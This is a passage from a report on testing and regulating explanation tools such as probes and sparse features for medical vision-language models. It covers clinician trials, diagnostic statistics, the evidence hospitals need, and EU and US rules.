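Many evaluations only collect clinicians' opinions, as with the radiologist who rated XpertXAI. For *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), two radiologists read ten CT scans alone, reviewed them again with a VLM's reasoning and draft report, and rated the output's quality and usefulness in a questionnaire. For *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists rated six reports. Such studies can reveal a confusing display or a missing feature, but they can't show that decisions improve. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful,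 even though they were almost ten points more accurate with the best format than with the worst.

### Probes and sparse features remain untested

None of these trials showed clinicians the output of a probe or a sparse feature, and no other published trial appears to have done so. The results for heatmaps and written concepts apply only partly to probes, because a probe gives clinicians a different kind of information.

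A heatmap only marks an area, which the doctor must then interpret, whereas a probe gives the probability of a specific finding. If doctors make better decisions with a probe, that may simply be because it detects the finding well.

Kayser and colleagues showed clinicians rationales that supported the model's answer, so their study doesn't show how doctors would respond to an explanation that contradicts it. A probe can produce such a conflict, for example by giving a high score for pneumothorax when the VLM answers "No". Chanda and colleagues' study doesn't test this either, because their model computed its diagnosis from the same features it used to explain it. With sparse features, there is also a risk that the feature is named incorrectly.

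The closest evidence on how doctors respond to a displayed probability comes from *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), an online experiment on breast cancer decisions with 28 health professionals. High confidence scores from the AI increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. A probe that displays "pneumothorax, 95%" could have the same effect when it is wrong.

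A trial could separate the value of the probe's score from the effect of calling it an explanation. One group of doctors would see the score labelled as the output of a second detector, and another would see the same score under the heading "findings represented by the model". If the second group accepted a wrong "No" more often, the heading would be harmful.

A third group could see scores from a different patient's film. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar control outside imaging, shuffling the explanations for ten cases without telling the clinicians. If doctors were just as confident and made the same decisions with another patient's scores, the panel would be reassuring them without its content affecting their decisions. Such a trial would have to use past cases so that the false scores couldn't affect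 anyone's care.

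## What clinicians and regulators would need before relying on this evidence

A trial can show whether one panel helps one group of doctors, but not how much a hospital should care about a model's internal states, a question people were arguing about before medical VLMs existed. The answer depends largely on what the hospital wants to do with the information. A developer looking for a fault can tolerate a higher error rate than a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home.

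### Is a well-tested black box enough?

Some people conclude from the history of medicine that hospitals should test whether software works and not worry too much about why. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites McCoy and colleagues (2021) as holding this view of medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

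According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warned in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations can help people understand a model in general but not decide about one patient. Users often can't tell whether an individual explanation makes sense, and fall back on intuition. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that doctors falsely believe they understand the model better.

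These critics' best evidence concerns heatmaps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively randomised a model's learned weights. Several heatmap methods kept highlighting similar areas, so the maps must have depended largely on edges and textures in the image. The review also cites a survey of radiology studies from 2016 to 2021, which found that only one of the 179 studies that included explanations formally measured their quality.

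Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals don't have to choose between explanations and thorough testing, because they should test a model thoroughly whether or not it comes with explanations. Trials often enrol unrepresentative patients, and their results go out of date, which is a bigger problem for software that a vendor keeps updating than for a drug like aspirin. Explanations can also help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

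*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of such a model, which identified high-risk patients at Mount Sinai hospital very well from their X-rays but did much worse elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for intensive-care patients. The paper uses the example to support explainability, but the example also supports the case against requiring it, since a test at another hospital was enough to expose the fault. An explanation would have helped the developers find the fault earlier and repair it.

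As critics argue, no probe result can replace measured accuracy. But accuracy on a test set is an average over patients like those in the set, so it is unlikely to reveal a shortcut that happens to work for all of them.

### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that hospitals and courts should use models that people can follow directly. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

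Even if a simple model's outputs closely match those of the model it is meant to explain, the two may use different information. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Similarly, a simple rule based on chest drains could reproduce a VLM's answers about pneumothorax, but that wouldn't show that the VLM uses drains.

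Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her evidence comes mostly from tabular data. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. She accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images but expects that developers can build some in without losing accuracy. Amann and colleagues think the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is real for many uses.

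For chest X-rays, concept bottleneck models come closest to the interpretable models Rudin recommends. The studies of XpertXAI and CLEAR showed that a doctor can follow how such a model gets from its concept scores to a prediction and still not know whether its "effusion" score measures effusion. Unlike vision-language models, concept bottleneck models also can't answer open-ended questions. So a hospital that wants a classifier for a few findings can follow Rudin's advice more easily than one that wants draft reports.

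Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to those that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly right. If a clinic finds that drawing ink on its photographs changes 12% of a model's answers, that finding is true of the model, even though it couldn't replace the model. Rudin suggests calling approximate explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Similarly, a hospital could call a probe "a second detector", which implies less than "what the model sees".

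There is little reason to choose an opaque model when an interpretable one performs as well. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reached much the same view in August 2026. HealthExec reports that Babic and colleagues, who think the enthusiasm for explanations is overstated, would even accept some loss of accuracy where people need to see that a procedure is fair.

### What doctors and patients are owed

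Amann and colleagues argue from medical ethics that patients can consent properly only if they understand what is being proposed, and that a doctor who can't say how a recommendation arose can't give them that understanding. A model designed to maximise survival might also recommend treatment that a patient would refuse because she cares more about avoiding suffering. A doctor who sees only the model's answer has little basis for overruling it and may follow it to avoid blame. Amann and colleagues accept that medicine often has to manage without explanations, but they don't think this excuses leaving one out when it is available.

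An explanation can cover how a system works in general or why it produced a particular result. For laboratory tests, doctors can give only the first kind. They can describe the chemistry of a blood test but can't explain why a given sample produced a given number. Patients seem to accept this, so there must be a further reason to require an explanation for each answer from a vision-language model, perhaps that the model can fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

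They want doctors to be able to tell patients, at a minimum, what goes into the system, what comes out and how it learned from examples. A doctor could explain all of this about MedGemma, as well as how often it misses a pneumothorax, without probing results.

An explanation must also be true to support informed consent. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that the model checked the image for air around his lung and detected none. If nobody has tested whether the model's output depends on that part of the image, she may have misinformed him while trying to respect his rights.

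Two more recent papers raise some of these doubts. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, question whether, and how far, explainability is worth seeking. Part of the difficulty is that a patient who asks "Why am I short of breath?" wants to know what is wrong with his body, and even a perfect account of the model's layer 20 wouldn't tell him that.

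### Useful to developers, risky at the bedside

A fourth position is that explanations are useful to developers and auditors but dangerous for untrained users. Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals can train their staff and that designers can make different tools for different people. They add that researchers often misuse p-values, but that this is no reason to abandon significance tests. Their reply is fair, but someone would still have to show that the training works.

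Explanations are harder to judge for images than for health records. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what glucose is and can judge whether it matters. But she can't tell from a highlighted area around a kidney whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. A probe names a finding instead of highlighting an area, but it may be detecting something other than that finding.

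Developers can deal with that uncertainty by altering the image, fitting another probe or patching a hidden state. A doctor with a patient waiting can't do any of this, even with training. This position therefore fits the evidence on probes and sparse features better than the other three do. The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar made a similar distinction for heatmaps. In Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, he calls them "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", although some practices were already using them for quality assurance.

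This needn't be a permanent ban, because a good probe could still serve as a detector at the bedside.

### Four uses and the standard for each

A developer looking for faults in a model can act on weak evidence, because a false lead wastes only a few days' work. She needs a probe or feature that works on new patients, and an experiment on the image or the model to check what it means. After fixing a fault, she has to measure accuracy again, because removing one shortcut can expose another.

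Before buying a model, a hospital needs tests of the exact version for sale on its own images. It should choose the findings and cut-offs before seeing any results. Otherwise, a vendor could try 200 probes and present the ten that look best. The hospital has good reason not to buy if the tests reveal a shortcut that changes the model's answers on local images. Because nobody can test for every shortcut, a clean audit is a much weaker reason to buy, and the hospital still has to measure accuracy.

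Once a model is in use, software can track the average of each probe score from week to week without labelled films. If the pneumothorax average jumps after the hospital installs a new X-ray machine, someone should investigate. But checking 14 findings each week at the usual 5% threshold would raise at least one false alarm in about half of all weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%), if the scores vary independently. Dividing the threshold by 14 reduces this to about 5% of weeks. A real alarm shows only that something has changed, so radiologists have to review a sample of films to find out whether the model has become less accurate.

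When a probe informs a decision about one patient, an error can lead directly to a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary procedure. A probe used this way is a diagnostic test, however the software labels it, and the hospital should hold it to the same standard as any other.

### What a positive probe result means for a patient

Take a hypothetical probe with 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity, used on 10,000 patients of whom 2% have the disease.

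| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 2,940 | 3,100 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 6,860 | 6,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The share of flagged patients who have the disease is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.294), or 5.2%, so about 19 of every 20 flags are false. The probe still misses 40 patients with the disease, who make up 0.6% of those it doesn't flag.

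The probe in this example isn't unusually bad. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, its AUC is about 0.83, close to Kale and Bajwa's result for MedGemma on ChestX-ray14. Its PPV is low mostly because the disease is rare. In an emergency clinic where 20% of patients had the disease, the same probe would have a PPV of 40%. To reach a PPV of 50% at a prevalence of 2%, it would need a specificity of 98.4%.

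Using the probe only to check a VLM's "No" answers lowers the PPV. Suppose the VLM catches half of the 200 cases and wrongly answers "Yes" for 5% of the other patients. That leaves 9,410 patients with a "No", including 100 with the disease. The probe would flag 2,873 of them, of whom 80 would have the disease, a PPV of 2.8%. This assumes that the probe catches 80% of the cases the VLM missed. It would probably catch fewer, because it reads hidden states from the same model, and cases that are hard for the VLM may also be hard for the probe. A hospital would have to measure the probe's sensitivity on the cases the VLM missed.

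The displayed probability can also be badly wrong. Researchers often fit probes on equal numbers of positive and negative films, as Kale and Bajwa did. Correcting the result for a hospital where 2% of patients have the disease means multiplying the odds by 0.02/0.98. A displayed 95% is odds of 19 to 1, which become 0.39 to 1, or 28%. A displayed 70% becomes 4.5%. This correction assumes that the probe was well calibrated on the balanced films and that only the prevalence differs.

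### The evidence to ask for

| Evidence | What the hospital should see |
|---|---|
| A fixed version | The exact model, probe, question wording and cut-off, with new tests after any change |
| An independent reference standard | Diagnoses from CT scans or from radiologists who didn't see the model's output |
| Shortcut controls | Results for patients with the same devices and type of view |
| A causal test | An experiment showing that the finding changes the model's answer |
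| External sites | Results from other hospitals, with the probe and cut-off unchanged |
| Subgroup results | Sensitivity and specificity by age, sex, ethnicity and scanner |
| Calibration | About 20% of patients with a score of 20% have the finding |
| A reader study | Clinicians' decisions with and without the score, including cases where the model is wrong |

The hospital can skip the causal test if it uses the probe only as a detector. It needs the test if anyone presents the score as an explanation of the VLM's answer, whether on the screen, in the manual or in a sales pitch. All the other items are required for decisions about patients.

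A fixed version also matters after something goes wrong. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, defines accountability as the ability to trace every decision to a specific version of the model. If clinicians are shown a probe's output, the record has to include the probe's version as well.

These studies need a lot of patients. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points either way takes

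n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 2%, the hospital would have to collect about 12,300 consecutive films to find them. If a tenth of those patients belong to some subgroup, the estimate for that subgroup rests on about 25 cases, and its margin of error is 16 points. Few hospitals could produce reliable subgroup results alone, so several would have to pool their data.

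Adding positive films from the archive makes the study cheaper, but it can make the probe look better than it is. Archives contain many obvious cases, and the probe would matter most for faint ones.

### What the rules require in Europe

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. An AI system qualifies if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the main duties of providers are to make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that cover logging, human oversight, performance and limitations.

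Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act's 2024 text come closest to requiring an explanation, but neither requires a provider to include an explanation tool or to test what a model's hidden states encode. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where applicable, any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output.

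The Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but according to the same review, that right doesn't apply to medical devices. EU data protection law doesn't give patients a general right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted diagnosis either.

The high-risk duties don't apply to medical devices yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

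In March 2026, the European Parliament backed moving products such as medical devices to a part of the EU AI Act where few of the Act's provisions apply directly, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes. The deal of 7 May moved only machinery there. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), medical devices got a more limited mechanism to reduce requirements that device law already covers. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* presents their high-risk status as settled.

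The AI Act's coverage of medical devices may not stay settled. The European Commission proposed a reform of device law in December 2025, and *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (Trevino, 21 September 2026) described the proposal as still open to change. Germany's TÜV association warned in a September 2026 press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act after all. The association's members earn money from testing and certifying products, so it has an interest in the outcome.

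Until 2028, European hospitals must rely mainly on the existing Medical Device Regulation. It requires manufacturers to support their claims with a clinical evaluation, but Amann and colleagues found no specific requirement that AI be explainable. The proposed reform could weaken the evidence that buyers see. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the reform would lower the risk class of some software and replace five-yearly recertification with risk-based reviews. According to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*, "clinical data" could also include studies in the scientific literature that have not been peer-reviewed. Much probe research first appears as preprints, which a manufacturer might then try to cite. The assessor would have to judge whether a good AUC on public films is relevant to patients.

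### What the rules require in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that analyses medical images as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from this regulation, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that imaging software can't qualify, whatever explanations come with it, including concept-based ones.

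The FDA, with the Canadian and British regulators, published nonbinding principles for good machine learning practice in 2021 and for transparency in June 2024. The principles encourage developers to tell users about training data, performance in subgroups, limitations and monitoring. The 2024 principles also mention information about the model itself "where appropriate".

The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 recommends what manufacturers should submit about an AI-enabled device, including its data, performance testing and labelling. Its final guidance from December 2024 covers plans that let a manufacturer update a model without a new submission, if the FDA has approved the types of change and the tests in advance. Such a plan can protect the model's accuracy but still allow an update that breaks a hospital's own probe, because the manufacturer may not know the probe exists.

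A hospital that fits its own probe and uses the score for diagnosis has probably made a medical device. It should ask its lawyers about this before displaying the score.

### Standards for reporting studies

STARD-AI (2025), a checklist for reporting studies of an AI system's diagnostic accuracy, would suit a study of a probe used as a detector well. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, small-scale evaluations in real clinics, including how people use the system and what errors occur, so it suits a first study of doctors who see a probe's score.

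Both checklists help readers judge a study, but they don't set a minimum accuracy, so a study can report every item and still have a poor result. There is no accepted equivalent for explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that two products can both claim to offer explainable AI while a buyer has no meaningful way to compare their explanations.

None of these laws, guidance documents or checklists appears to require evidence about a model's internal representations. That is reasonable when the manufacturer makes no claims about those representations. But if a manufacturer advertises that its model "recognises pneumothorax the way a radiologist does", a regulator could ask for evidence under the ordinary rule that manufacturers must support their claims.

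### Getting access to the model

Anyone can download MedGemma and read its hidden states, but buyers of closed products usually can only send in a film and get back an answer, perhaps with a score. Becker's Hospital Review's *The reasons hospitals have an algorithmic aversion* reports that hospital IT teams often can't see an AI tool's input data or source code. Rudin counts a proprietary model as a black box even if its workings are simple, and notes that companies profit from keeping those workings secret.

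Steering experiments require access to a model's weights, which limits who can check a vendor's claims. Harrison.ai could publish steering experiments on Harrison.Rad 1.5 because it had the weights, but an outsider without them can't add the random-vector control those experiments lacked.

Regulators may be able to get more access to a model than hospitals can. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act allows the outside body that assesses a high-risk device to demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if other checks have proved insufficient. With that access, an assessor could run probes and patching experiments, provided it had staff who knew how.

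Even without access to the model's hidden states, a hospital can measure the sensitivity, specificity and calibration of a probe score if the vendor supplies one. It can require the vendor by contract to give notice of every new version and keep the old one available during testing. It can also ask the vendor to run an agreed set of tests of the model's internals on the hospital's films and hand over all the results, or to let an independent auditor run the tests under a confidentiality agreement.

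If the vendor refuses, the hospital can still submit altered X-rays, such as one copy with the trapped air removed and another with the chest drain removed.
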